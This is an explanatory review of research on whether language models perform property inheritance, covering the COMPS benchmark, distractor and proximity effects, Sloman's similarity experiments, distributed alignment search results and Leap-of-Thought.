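Introducing an invented animal did not lower accuracy, which suggests that the models were not just recalling sentences such as "a horse has hooves" word for word. Adding the distractor lowered accuracy by 9.7 points in one position and 21.7 in the other. The 47.2% accuracy does not differ significantly from chance.

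The two distractor versions differ only in the order of their first two sentences, so a model that used the facts in them would do equally well on both. The models' accuracy averaged across both orders was 53.2%, barely better than guessing.

A model that always attributed the property to the most recently introduced animal would score 100% when the distractor came first and 0% when it came immediately before the conclusion. The left-to-right models tended towards this pattern, scoring much worse in the second case. Misra and colleagues call this a proximity effect.

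GPT-J showed this effect most strongly. With the distractor in between, its accuracy was 23.8%, which is 26.2 points below chance. That figure includes only the pairs for which GPT-J had preferred the right animal in the plain sentences. In about three out of four such pairs, it gave a property like "has hooves" a higher probability for a horse than for a dog, but a higher probability for the invented dog than for the invented horse.

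In both left-to-right families, the effect was worse in larger models, although they were generally more accurate on the plain facts. The other 13 models also did worse with a distractor, but its position had no consistent effect on them. Misra and colleagues think this is because these models use context on both sides of a word.

### The check on GPT-3

GPT-J was small by 2022 standards, so Misra and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The largest version, davinci, has 175 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as GPT-J. OpenAI charged for access, so the researchers used a sample of 1,200 pairs from each subset.

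All four sizes of GPT-3 scored below chance with the distractor between. Davinci, the largest model, did better there than curie, the next largest, so accuracy did not fall steadily with size as it had in the smaller families. With the distractor before, accuracy rose with size up to curie and then dropped back towards chance in davinci.

The check also included three later versions of davinci, which OpenAI had trained further on human demonstrations and, in two cases, on computer code. Training on code might help because code requires keeping track of which name refers to what. All four models scored about 91% with a single invented animal, but none of the later versions was more reliable than the original with a distractor. text-davinci-002 scored below chance with the distractor in either position. Where another version improved with the distractor before, it got worse with the distractor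 between, as one would expect if the extra training had only strengthened the preference for the most recent animal.

Davinci's drop from 91% to below 50% is more informative than the averages for the smaller models. Its failures cannot come mainly from ignorance about horses and dogs, since it could pass the version with one invented animal.

### Changing the invented words

Misra and colleagues also replaced the four invented words with others built from random letters, such as "kifosa" and "lepuvu". With one invented animal, a model's preference stayed the same for 93.1% of pairs on average. With a distractor, it stayed the same for only 73.9% in the "before" condition and 73.0% in the "between" condition.

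They took the overall agreement of 80% as a sign that the choice of words had not biased the results, and the broad pattern did hold. GPT-J, for example, was still far below chance. But replacing an invented name, which carries no information about hooves, changed the answer on roughly one in four distractor items. This is consistent with a model that has no firm basis for choosing between the two animals.

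Changing "a wug is a robin" to "a wug is a type of robin" had less effect. Preferences stayed the same for 90% of pairs on average.

### Passing the item without the fact

The models scored slightly higher on the invented animals (68.9%) than on the real ones (67.1%). This is odd, because the test with invented animals ought to be at least as hard. To work out that a fep has hooves, a model needs to know that horses have hooves and then apply that knowledge to the fep.

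Some models must therefore have passed an inheritance item after failing the plain fact behind it. Misra and colleagues call these successes spurious. Among the pairs where a model had preferred the wrong real animal, it preferred the right invented one 41.3% of the time without a distractor, 55.6% with the distractor before, and 42.8% with it between.

A reasoner that passed on exactly what it believed about horses and dogs would score 0% on these pairs, because if it considered hooves more likely for dogs than for horses, it would also consider them more likely for a fep that is a dog than for a fep that is a horse. Each spurious success raises a model's accuracy even though it is evidence against consistent inheritance.

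Combining these percentages with the overall averages gives an estimate of accuracy on the remaining pairs, where the model got the plain fact right. These estimates, shown in the middle column, are rough because averages over 22 models do not combine exactly.

| Subset | Accuracy when the plain fact was right | Accuracy when the plain fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | about 82% | 41.3% |
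| Distractor before | about 61% | 55.6% |
| Distractor between | about 49% | 42.8% |

With one invented animal, models scored about 40 points higher when they got the plain fact right, as inheritance predicts. With a distractor, the difference was only five or six points, so the models' knowledge about horses and dogs had little influence on which of the two invented animals they favoured. The overall averages do not show this, because a model could also have scored near 50% by applying its knowledge correctly to half of the items and failing on the rest for another reason.

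Misra and colleagues conclude that many of the successes probably come from superficial cues. Some of them may have explanations more favorable to the models. If a model assigns a property nearly the same probability for both animals, almost any change in the text may reverse its preference. Testing with the plain sentence may also underestimate a model's knowledge. "A horse" could begin a story or a news report, whereas "Therefore, a fep" suggests that a general fact will follow. In the example above, GPT-J's score for "has hooves" was indeed closer to zero in the version with the invented animal. Under each of these explanations, the remedy is to count only pairs where the model gets the plain fact right. Misra and colleagues did this, and the effects of the distractor remained.

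### What COMPS does not test

COMPS uses the penguin only as the wrong answer. Its score is comparative, so a model never has to reject the claim that the penguin flies.

Most of the wrong answers are not exceptions to a general rule. One item compares an owl with a squirrel for "can fly", and the example above compares a horse with a dog for "has hooves". Squirrels and dogs lack these properties, but they are not exceptions, because mammals do not fly or have hooves by default. Penguins are an exception because birds fly by default. Misra and colleagues do not report separate accuracy for pairs that involve exceptions, so a model could do well on COMPS as a whole and still do badly on those pairs.

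The property also comes from "robin", and the word "bird" doesn't have to appear. The item tests whether the model can extend a property of robins to a wug, which is only the last step in the chain from bird to robin to wug. Leap-of-Thought starts from the wider category instead.

If robins fly, a wug is a robin, and nothing else is known about the wug, all of the formal systems conclude that it flies. COMPS therefore cannot show which of these systems a model resembles. COMPS items also never add a fact that should remove an earlier conclusion, which a test of default inheritance must do.

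Finally, nobody tested people on the items, so the results do not show a difference between models and people. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people might also be distracted, but argue that models should meet the standard anyway. That is reasonable for someone who wants to rely on a model's conclusions.

### The objection that the models had no instructions

Misra and colleagues tested the models zero-shot, meaning without instructions or worked examples. They discuss a criticism of this practice that Andrew Lampinen made in 2022. Psychologists explain the task to human participants and often let them practise, but a language model given only a sentence about wugs has little indication of what should follow, because it has learned to continue text by many writers with different purposes and beliefs. It may therefore fail for lack of context, even if it could do the reasoning.

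Misra and colleagues accepted the criticism but saw a problem with the obvious remedy of giving the model worked examples. If the right animal comes first in every example, a model can learn to choose the first animal and ignore the facts, so a fair test with examples would need extra controls.

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, carried out such a test. They used the distractor items, such as one in which a gek is a beaver and a wif is a gorilla, and the property is having a flat tail. They tested 12 models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters:

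- **Eight models trained only to predict text.** GPT-2 XL (2019), OPT-6.7B (2022), two sizes of Llama 2 (2023), Mistral-7B (2023), and OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B (all 2024).
- **Four instruction-tuned models.** These are versions of OLMo, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 that their developers had trained further to follow instructions.

Each model received between zero and six worked examples, with or without instructions. One set of instructions explained that aliens had arrived on Earth with their own words for its animals, and asked the model to help them learn about those animals. The examples and the test items had no animals, properties or invented words in common, so a model could not copy an answer. There were ten sets of examples and 256 test pairs.

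To control for position, the first invented animal was always the right answer in some sets of examples, and the second was always right in others. Each model was then tested on items that followed the pattern in its examples and items that broke it. A model that had learned only "choose the first" would score 100% on items that followed the pattern and 0% on those that broke it, while a model that used the facts would do equally well on both. Across all combinations of settings, this came to 2,420 experiments per model.

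The test also has two forms. The original form compares the probability of "has a flat tail" after each name. The other compares the probabilities of the two names as answers to the question "Which one of them has a flat tail?" Misra and colleagues expected position to matter more in the question form because the possible answers are the names themselves, so a rule about position directly selects one of them.

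### What the examples changed

In the original form, the eight models without instruction tuning started at about chance on average, as in 2022. They improved steadily with more examples and came close to their accuracy on plain facts about real animals, which is about the best one could expect. Most did so whether or not the test items followed the pattern. Llama-2-13B and OLMo-7B sometimes relied on position when given no instructions.

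This largely supports Lampinen's objection. At least some of the failure in 2022 came from how the test presented the task, since models could handle the same kind of item after seeing a few examples. Without examples, these eight models stayed at chance even when given instructions.

With the question form, by contrast, about 11 of 16 cases (eight models, each with and without instructions) fitted the prediction that models would rely on position. In nine of those cases, this drastically reduced accuracy on the items that broke the pattern, sometimes to below chance. The effect was clearest in GPT-2 XL, OPT-6.7B, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B occasionally followed the pattern too, but their accuracy stayed above chance and close to its level on the plain facts.

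The facts and the required inference are the same in both forms, so a person who had worked out that the gek is the beaver could complete the sentence or answer the question. The models' success in the original form is real but narrow, because several of them failed after a simple change of format. Misra and colleagues also reported each model's results with whichever of four instructions suited it best, so the results with instructions somewhat favour the models.

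The four instruction-tuned models did better, and with instructions they were consistently above chance in both forms. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy hardly changed with the number of examples, so it apparently did not need them to identify the task. In the question form, OLMo-7B's tuned version still strongly favored the first animal. It did better on items where the first animal was correct, even after examples in which the second had always been correct. This is a different fault from copying the pattern in the examples, and the design could detect it only because it included examples of both kinds.

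These experiments show that some models from 2023 and 2024 could keep two invented animals apart, which models from 2021 mostly could not. They add no evidence about exceptions, because they still used the penguin, or the gorilla, only as a wrong answer.

### COMPS since 2024

Nobody appears to have published results on the distractor items for the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026. This may be partly because developers often do not release the probabilities that the original form requires, though the question form would be easy to run. The instruction-tuned models of 2024, with no more than 9 billion parameters, already scored above chance, so GPT-J's 23.8% is a poor guide to current models.

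He, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *XCOMPS*, translated part of the collection into 16 more languages and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024. They used only plain sentences, without invented animals or distractors, so they tested whether the model knew the facts it would need for inheritance. As in the English results from 2022, the model did well when the wrong concept was random (a wren instead of a toaster for "is used for heating food") and worse when it was similar (a coffee maker). It also did worse in languages with less training text, so a missing fact could more easily explain a failure on an inheritance item in Hungarian, for example, than in English.

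Most other recent use of COMPS involves small models that researchers train from scratch. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly as much language as a child hears. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, describe COMPS as one of three hidden tasks, which the organizers revealed two weeks before the deadline so that entrants could not tailor their models to it. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) notes that COMPS is also part of the official evaluation for 2026. *Baby Scale* (2026) uses it for models trained on the speech that individual children heard, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses it for other models with little training data. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracks accuracy on COMPS during training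 to measure when a model learns the properties of things.

These uses mostly treat COMPS as a single measure of knowledge about concepts, which can hide the difference between its subsets. *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment. Before training small models on about 10 million words, Bylinina set the starting values for many words from pictures of the things they name. This was meant to give the model some information about what a banana looks like, for example, before it was trained on any text about bananas.

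Accuracy was 1.37 points higher on the base items and 3.65 points higher on the items with one invented animal than it was for otherwise identical models that started from random values. Both gains appeared in all nine versions of the experiment. With a distractor, the gain was about zero. Bylinina suggests that models answer the distractor items mainly from superficial cues. Her result fits the 2022 results, where knowing the plain fact helped a great deal with one invented animal but very little with two, because the model must also keep track of which animal the fact applies to.

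## Category membership and similarity in inheritance judgments

A COMPS item pairs an invented animal with a real property. Researchers can also do the reverse and give real categories an invented property, which shows how the relation between two familiar kinds affects the inference. If birds have an invented property, strict inheritance implies that robins and penguins have it too, because both are birds. But robins resemble the average bird more than penguins do, and a reasoner might rely on that resemblance and ignore category membership.

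### Sloman's experiments on people

*Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (Sloman, 1998) reports five experiments in which people judged short arguments. One argument was that all electronic equipment has parts made of germanium, and therefore all stereos do. Sloman chose properties that participants could not explain, so they had to rely mostly on the relation between the two categories.

The conclusion follows if stereos are electronic equipment. Participants agreed that they are, yet often failed to draw the inference. Their judgments tended to be proportional to the similarity between the two categories. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2025) summarize the bird example, in which people were more likely to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both are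 birds. Sloman found that people neglected category links in this way for natural kinds, artifacts and social kinds. He concluded that people might work out how similar the two categories are without consulting a stored hierarchy at all.

Anyone who accepts that all birds have a property, and that penguins are birds, should be as sure that penguins have it as that robins do. Some doubt about penguins would be reasonable if the premise were the generic "birds have this property". Sloman found the effect even when the wording made the quantifier unambiguous, which counts against the explanation that participants took "all birds" loosely to mean birds in general.

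Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, found a related failure with categories narrowed by adjectives. People who believe a property is true of all sofas should also believe it is true of all uncomfortable handmade sofas, but in a series of experiments they did not consistently do so. Ignorance of the category link can't explain this, because the phrase contains the word "sofas".

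Stating the link between a category and its member helps people apply the category's properties to the member. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Versus Similarity Relations in Known Categories*, an adaptation of Sloman's study, 49 participants judged how probable a conclusion was, given a fact. One condition supplied only the fact and the conclusion, such as "all wood is fibrous" and "all pine is fibrous". The other also stated the link, that all pines are wood. Agreement was higher when participants saw the link (F(1,48) = 69.53, p < 0.001), so some failures in such experiments may occur because people don't think of a link they know. How typical the member was of its category also had a clear effect (F(1,48) = 45.39, p < 0.001), but this effect is harder to interpret because a further analysis suggested that the type of category might matter more than typicality.

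### An invented property and real categories

Rodriguez and colleagues tested language models on the same kind of argument. A typical prompt is "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?", followed by an instruction to answer yes or no. The prompt supplies the property (a nonce word), but the link between robins and birds has to come from the model's weights.

The categories came from THINGS, a collection of 1,854 kinds of object, each assigned to one or more wider categories. After removing objects that they could not match to a sense in WordNet, Rodriguez and colleagues had 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as "toy" and "doll". For each category they added as many non-members as it had members, which brought the total to 4,032 pairs. Half of the non-members were those most similar to the category, and half were the least similar. The 28 birds, for example,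 were matched with 14 non-birds that resemble birds and 14 that do not.

Any such selection depends on how one measures similarity, so Rodriguez and colleagues used two measures and built a set of 4,032 pairs for each. Both measures represent each concept as a vector, or list of numbers, and calculate similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine near 1 means the concepts are very similar.

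- **Word-sense similarity** comes from the contexts in which a word appears in text. Each sense of a word has its own vector, so the bat that flies is distinct from the bat that hits a ball.
- **Human-derived similarity** comes from a model called SPoSE, which its developers fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, such as a crow, a sparrow and a ship. Each vector has 49 numbers. Similarities calculated from them correlate at up to 0.9 with people's direct ratings.

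SPoSE had no vectors for the wider categories, so Rodriguez and colleagues averaged the vectors of each category's members. A robin's similarity to "bird" is therefore its closeness to the average bird in the collection, which is roughly what psychologists mean by typicality.

On this measure, eagles score 0.95 for similarity to birds, bees 0.92, pelicans 0.90, gazelles 0.87, penguins 0.82 and cabinets 0.08. A reasoner using only these scores would extend a new property of birds to bees before penguins. Such cases can distinguish the two accounts, because in most everyday examples the members of a category are also the things that resemble it. As Rodriguez and colleagues point out, Sloman never asked whether people would extend a property from birds to something like a bat, so his results cannot show whether similarity replaces membership or only adjusts an inference that membership permits.

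### How the four models answered

The models were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 (2023), Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024), and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 (2024). All four are instruction-tuned. In initial trials, the versions without instruction tuning did worse at inheritance.

A model assigns some probability to "Yes" and some to "No", with the remainder going to other words. Rodriguez and colleagues ignored the remainder and calculated

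P(yes) = p(Yes) / [p(Yes) + p(No)].

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, P(yes) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. An answer is correct if P(yes) is above 0.5 for a member or below 0.5 for a non-member, and taxonomic sensitivity is the proportion of correct answers. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the order of the pairs by P(yes) matches their order by similarity. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

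| Model | Taxonomic sensitivity, word-sense pairs | Taxonomic sensitivity, human-derived pairs | Correlation with word-sense similarity | Correlation with human-derived similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

Guessing would give a taxonomic sensitivity of 0.5, but a model with little knowledge of categories could do much better. If it answered yes to everything except the dissimilar non-members, such as cabinets for birds, it would get three quarters of the pairs right without distinguishing penguins from bees. The models beat that figure by 9 to 15 points on the word-sense pairs and by 4 to 10 on the human-derived pairs. They evidently used category membership, but the margin is smaller than a comparison with guessing suggests.

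Two further checks make it unlikely that the models were responding to the word "daxable" itself. Rodriguez and colleagues replaced "are daxable" with "have feps" in half of the items, and taxonomic sensitivity hardly changed. They also wrote items in which the premise and the question used different properties, such as asking whether robins have feps given that birds are daxable. The right answer to these items is "no" for both members and non-members of the category, and the models gave it 83% to 98% of the time.

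The correlations warrant more caution because membership and similarity overlap in the data. Pair counts that Rodriguez and colleagues report for a later experiment imply that, on the human-derived measure, about two thirds of the pairs above the category's median similarity involved a member of the category, compared with one third of the pairs below it. A model whose answers depended only on membership would therefore still answer yes more often for similar pairs. On the word-sense measure, the two shares were almost equal, so the overlap explains less of the correlations there, which were weaker.

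The better evidence for an effect of similarity comes from comparing members with members and non-members with non-members. On average, P(yes) was higher for the more similar pairs. For members it was mostly above 0.5 whether they were similar or not, and for non-members it was seldom above 0.5. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with an average above 0.5 for similar non-members on the human-derived measure. Gemma 2 9B gave these answers for two of the categories:

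| Type of pair | If garden tools are daxable, are these? (human-derived) | P(yes) | If sea animals are daxable, are these? (word-sense) | P(yes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, high similarity | Shovels | 0.99 | Whales | 0.99 |
| Member, low similarity | Hoses | 0.76 | Coral | 0.74 |
| Non-member, high similarity | Spears | 0.55 | Aquariums | 0.42 |
| Non-member, low similarity | Ham | 0.01 | Racks | 0.05 |

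Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that when people make these inferences, category membership sets the limits and similarity adjusts the strength. These figures fit that suggestion, although the spears show that the limits are not firm.

Uncertainty about category membership may also explain the results for hoses and coral. Many people would hesitate to call a hose a tool or coral an animal, and a model with similar uncertainty will be less likely to extend the property to them. Sloman's participants had affirmed the category links, so this uncertainty could not explain their answers in the same way. Rodriguez and colleagues do not report asking the models whether they accepted each link. Adding "coral is a sea animal" to the prompt would help settle the question, as stating the category link did in the experiment with pine and wood.

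### Distributed alignment search

Even perfect answers would not show how a model arrived at them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore examined the models' internal states with distributed alignment search, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. It tests whether part of a network's internal state plays the role of a particular variable by changing that part and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

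A language model processes a prompt in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector of numbers, called activations, and updates that vector in a series of layers. If the model infers that robins are birds, that information should be somewhere in these vectors, but it may be spread over hundreds of numbers that also encode other things.

The search has five steps.

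1. **Propose a causal graph.** A causal graph is a diagram of variables and how they determine one another. Here it contains a variable for "B is a kind of A", which is true for birds and robins and false for birds and orchids. If the properties match, the output is "yes" when this variable is true and "no" when it is false.
2. **Choose two prompts.** The base prompt might ask whether orchids are daxable given that birds are, and the source prompt might ask the same about robins. According to the graph, giving the variable in the base prompt the value it has in the source prompt should change the answer from "no" to "yes".
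3. **Rotate the activations.** A rotation expresses the same vector along new axes. The search looks for a rotation that collects the information about the variable in a few coordinates, separate from everything else.
4. **Swap those coordinates.** The researchers run the model on the base prompt, replace the chosen coordinates with those from the source prompt, rotate the vector back, and let the model finish. Everything else in the base prompt's vector stays as it was.
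5. **Adjust and test.** Training adjusts the rotation, and not the language model, until the answers after a swap match the graph's predictions as often as possible. The researchers then measure the match on pairs of prompts that they kept out of training.

For step 4, write h_b and h_s for the base and source vectors at the same token and layer, and R for the rotation. Let m be a list with a 1 for each coordinate to be swapped and a 0 for each of the others. The new vector is

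h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ R h_b + m ⊙ R h_s],

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Rodriguez and colleagues used a variant called Boundless DAS, in which training also determines how many coordinates to swap.

A toy example shows why the rotation is necessary. Suppose a vector has only two numbers, whose sum encodes membership and whose difference encodes something unrelated. The base vector is (3, 1), with sum 4 and difference 2, and the source vector is (1, 5), with sum 6 and difference −4. Swapping only the sum requires a vector with sum 6 and difference 2, which is (4, 2). Copying either number from the source would give (1, 1) or (3, 5), neither of which sums to 6. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the sum on one axis and the difference on the other, up to a constant factor, so one can be swapped without changing the other.

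The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of prompt pairs for which the model's answer after the swap matches the graph's prediction. A score of 1 would mean that the chosen coordinates behave exactly like the variable in the graph, and guessing would give about 0.5. Rodriguez and colleagues again read the answer from P(yes), so any change in P(yes) that crosses 0.5 counts as a change of answer.

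### Training sets that separate membership from similarity

The training pairs determine what a rotation can learn. If every member in the training set resembles its category and no non-member does, coordinates that encode similarity will work as well in training as coordinates that encode membership. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore varied the pairs in both training and testing.

The balanced setting used 3,000 training prompts and 1,018 test prompts, with members and non-members at both levels of similarity. Relying on similarity often leads to the wrong answer in such a set, so training should favour coordinates that encode membership.

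A rotation has many adjustable numbers, so enough training might force the expected outputs from a network that does not represent the variable. To test for this, Rodriguez and colleagues added a control setting in which the search tried to produce the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "Yes" and "No". If the search could impose any mapping, it would score as well here as in the balanced setting. It always scored lower, so the high scores in the balanced setting depend at least partly on how the models handle the task.

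In the ambiguous setting, training used only similar members and dissimilar non-members, such as whales and racks for "sea animal", so membership and similarity always agreed. One test set was of the same kind. The other contained only dissimilar members and similar non-members, such as coral and aquariums, so membership and similarity always conflicted. Scores were substantially lower on the second test set in every model and at every position in the prompt. The rotations trained in this setting apparently relied more on similarity than on membership.

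This result alone is weak evidence about how the models store membership, because training did not push the search toward membership. Training in the balanced setting did, so Rodriguez and colleagues took the rotations from that setting and tested them on the conflicts.

| Model | Word-sense, balanced test | Word-sense, conflicts only | Human-derived, balanced test | Human-derived, conflicts only |
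|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Scores fell by 17 or 18 points with the human-derived measure, but by only 3 to 5 with the word-sense measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the coordinates responsible for inheritance contain information about both category membership and similarity, which they describe as "fundamentally entangled" in these models.

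Part of the difference between the two measures may come from the training sets. About half of the balanced training prompts for the word-sense measure were conflicts, compared with about a third for the human-derived measure. This gave the search more chances to learn from conflicts with the word-sense measure, where it later handled them better. The human-derived measure may also be closer to whatever similarity the models use, since it correlates more highly with their answers. The results do not show how much each factor contributed.

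### Where the effect appears in the network

Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the search at many layers and at several tokens in the prompt. Swapping activations at the premise noun ("birds") produced a poor match with the graph. The best matches came at the last token of the conclusion noun ("robins"), around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and between layers 10 and 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Scores were also high at the last token of the prompt, at a later layer. In Gemma 2 9B, the best layer was 15 at the conclusion noun and 35 at the end of the prompt. In the other three models, the best layer was 10 at the conclusion noun and 15 at the end of the prompt.

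The failure at the premise noun is unsurprising in left-to-right models. The activations at "birds" cannot reflect whether the prompt will ask about robins or orchids, so the model can represent the relation between the two categories only from the second noun onwards. The search shows that the relation is already available at that noun, in the earlier or middle layers, before the model processes the instruction to answer yes or no.

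### Whether similarity alone could explain the scores

The conflict pairs are also evidence against a purely similarity-based account. In these pairs, high similarity always goes with non-membership, so coordinates that encoded only similarity would predict the wrong value every time and score close to 0. The actual scores of 0.63 to 0.67 are well below those on the balanced test but still above 0.5, which means the predictions follow membership more often than similarity.

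Another test is to reverse the nouns. Both measures give the same similarity between robins and birds in either order, even though only the robin is a kind of the other. A model that relied only on similarity should therefore give the same answer to "if birds are daxable, are robins?" and "if robins are daxable, are birds?"

Rodriguez and colleagues also swapped the two nouns in every category-member pair and counted how often a model's answer changed from "yes" to "no". The answer changed for 24% of the pairs in Gemma 2 2B, 37% in Mistral 7B, 38% in Llama 3 8B and 49% in Gemma 2 9B. These low figures are not necessarily failures, because extending a property from robins to birds is property induction. People also do this, and it can be reasonable even though it isn't inheritance.

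The results from inside the models are more informative. Rodriguez and colleagues selected cases where a swap of internal coordinates had correctly changed "no" to "yes", reversed the nouns in both prompts, and made the same swap again. If the coordinates encoded only similarity, the swap should usually have produced "yes" again. At the conclusion noun, it did so in 7% to 8% of cases for Gemma 2 9B and 6% to 16% for Llama 3 8B, depending on the similarity measure. In these two models, the coordinates apparently distinguish a category from its member. The figures were 29% to 40% for Mistral 7B. For Gemma 2 2B they were 71% to 77%, which is much closer to what a symmetrical relation would produce.

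However, the result for Gemma 2 2B depended heavily on the prompt. With slightly different wording and its developers' conversation format, the model's answers changed from "yes" to "no" for 55% of the pairs instead of 24%. The internal figures fell to 22% and 27%. Apparent findings about how a model represents categories may therefore partly reflect how the prompt was written.

### The case for treating atypical members differently

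Rodriguez and colleagues compare the effect of similarity to the content effects found in other reasoning tasks, where people and models are swayed by an argument's content as well as its form. A more charitable reading is that their prompt uses the generic "birds are daxable", not "all birds are daxable", so any bird could be an exception. Penguins already lack one property that birds have by default, so a reasoner might sensibly be less confident that they have a new one.

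Suppose robins have all 20 of the properties birds have by default, and penguins have 17. If a new property behaves like the old ones, the chance that penguins have it is 17/20, or 85%, while robins are nearly certain to have it. A reasoner that understood category membership perfectly would therefore still give graded answers. Similar reasoning applies outside the category. If birds are daxable, perhaps animals in general are, so bees are more likely to be daxable than cabinets are.

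This reading predicts the graded probabilities, with an average P(yes) that is lower for atypical members but still above 0.5. It also fits the choice of an invented property. Some properties follow the biological hierarchy, so bears and whales are likely to share details of their anatomy. Tigers and eagles are more likely to share other properties, such as studying food before attacking. "Daxable" does not indicate which kind of property it is, so a cautious reasoner might give some weight to both.

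Caution accounts less well for the drop in interchange intervention accuracy. An answer lowers that score only if it lands on the wrong side of 0.5, and a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.76 leaves the answer at "yes". Caution would produce a "no" only if the reasoner thought an atypical member was more likely to lack the property than to have it. In the example, a penguin would have to lack more than 10 of the 20 properties, which is implausible. Caution also does not explain why a similar non-member, such as a spear, would ever get a "yes".

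A simpler explanation for the drop may be that interchange intervention accuracy compares the model's answer after a swap with the correct answer, not with its own answer to the source prompt. Suppose a model misclassifies coral as a plant and therefore answers "no" when asked about coral. Swapping the relevant coordinates from that prompt into another one will produce "no" there too. This counts as a failure even though the swap transferred the model's judgment faithfully.

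The scores on the balanced test are almost the same as the models' ordinary accuracy. On the human-derived pairs, they were 0.80, 0.83, 0.80 and 0.85, while taxonomic sensitivity was 0.79, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.85. If the models answered more of the conflict pairs wrongly, the score would fall there even if one set of coordinates encoded only the model's own classification of members. Similarity would still influence the result, but earlier, by affecting which things the model classifies as members. This error is different from classifying coral as an animal but not attributing animal properties to it.

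Scoring only conflict pairs that the model answers correctly without any swap could separate the two. Rodriguez and colleagues applied such a filter when they reversed the nouns, but describe none for the main comparison. Their results therefore support the claim that similarity affects the information these models use for inheritance. They give weaker support to the claim that membership and similarity are inseparable in the models, since the search was limited to rotations and used 3,000 training prompts, and another method might separate them.

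The charitable reading also predicts what should happen if the premise is changed to "all birds are daxable." This wording rules out exceptions, so a reasoner who doubted the conclusion about penguins because they might be an exception should become equally sure that penguins and robins are daxable. A model that remained less sure about penguins would be making the mistake that Sloman found in people. None of the four prompt wordings that Rodriguez and colleagues list includes a quantifier.

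Comparing penguins with pelicans would also help. Pelicans score 0.90 on the human-derived similarity measure and penguins 0.82, so similarity alone predicts a modest difference between them. Rational closure predicts a sharper difference, since pelicans inherit the new property but the drowning problem leaves it open whether penguins do. Under lexicographic closure, both inherit it. Distinguishing these accounts would require items that pair known exceptions with ordinary members equally similar to the category, whereas Rodriguez and colleagues sorted members only by similarity to the category.

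## When the category link is stored in the model's weights

The prompts about daxable birds gave the model a property of birds without specifying which animals are birds. *Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) had already used this arrangement with real properties. In its main example, a model wrongly answers that a whale does not have a belly button. After a user adds "a mammal has a belly button", the model answers correctly, although nothing in the text connects whales with mammals. This is property inheritance, because the model applies a property of a category to one of its members. The user supplies the premise about mammals, and the premise that whales are mammals is stored in the weights.

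### Training a model to use the links it has

Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, by training it further on examples of this task. Each example consisted of a list of statements and a claim to mark as true or false. The facts came from WordNet and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge.

For the claim about whales, the list might include "a mammal has a belly button", "a fish does not have a belly button" and some unhelpful statements that share a word with the claim. The same list could accompany the false claim that a salmon has a belly button. In either case, the model has to know whether the animal is a mammal or a fish. Only half of the training examples also stated the category links. When Talmor and colleagues included the links in every example, the model learned to answer "false" whenever a link was missing.

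The 30,906 training examples and 1,289 test items had no subjects or objects in common. The table gives accuracy on the test items, where guessing would yield 50%. The second model is RoBERTa-large again, but fine-tuned on general yes-or-no questions and on reasoning from stated rules. The third, ESIM, is an older design that starts from a fixed vector for each word.

| What the model received | RoBERTa, trained on this task | RoBERTa, trained on other tasks | ESIM, trained on this task |
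|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, without the statements needed to derive it | 65.2% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| The claim, the property and the category link | 99.7% | 98.4% | 79.8% |
| The claim and the property, but no category link | 88.8% | 79.1% | 76.1% |

In the last row, RoBERTa had to supply the link itself, and its accuracy was still almost 24 points higher than without the property. Accuracy fell to 55.6% when a meaningless word replaced the subject of the claim, so the wording of the statements alone was little help. However, ESIM gained about 15 points from the property statements with only word vectors to connect whales to mammals, so a general association between the two words may be enough for many of the items.

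A better test is whether the model's answers depend on the links it has stored. Talmor and colleagues asked RoBERTa separately about each link an item required, such as whether a whale is a mammal. Its accuracy was 99.7% on items where it had all the links right, 70.0% where it had some wrong, and 13.0% where it had all of them wrong. Adding the correct links to the prompt wherever the model had been mistaken raised overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%.

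The 13.0% is good evidence of inheritance, because a model that classifies whales as fish should answer the question about belly buttons incorrectly. In COMPS, by contrast, models that failed the plain fact about the real animals still passed 41.3% of the items with one invented animal. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Talmor and colleagues trained their model for the task.

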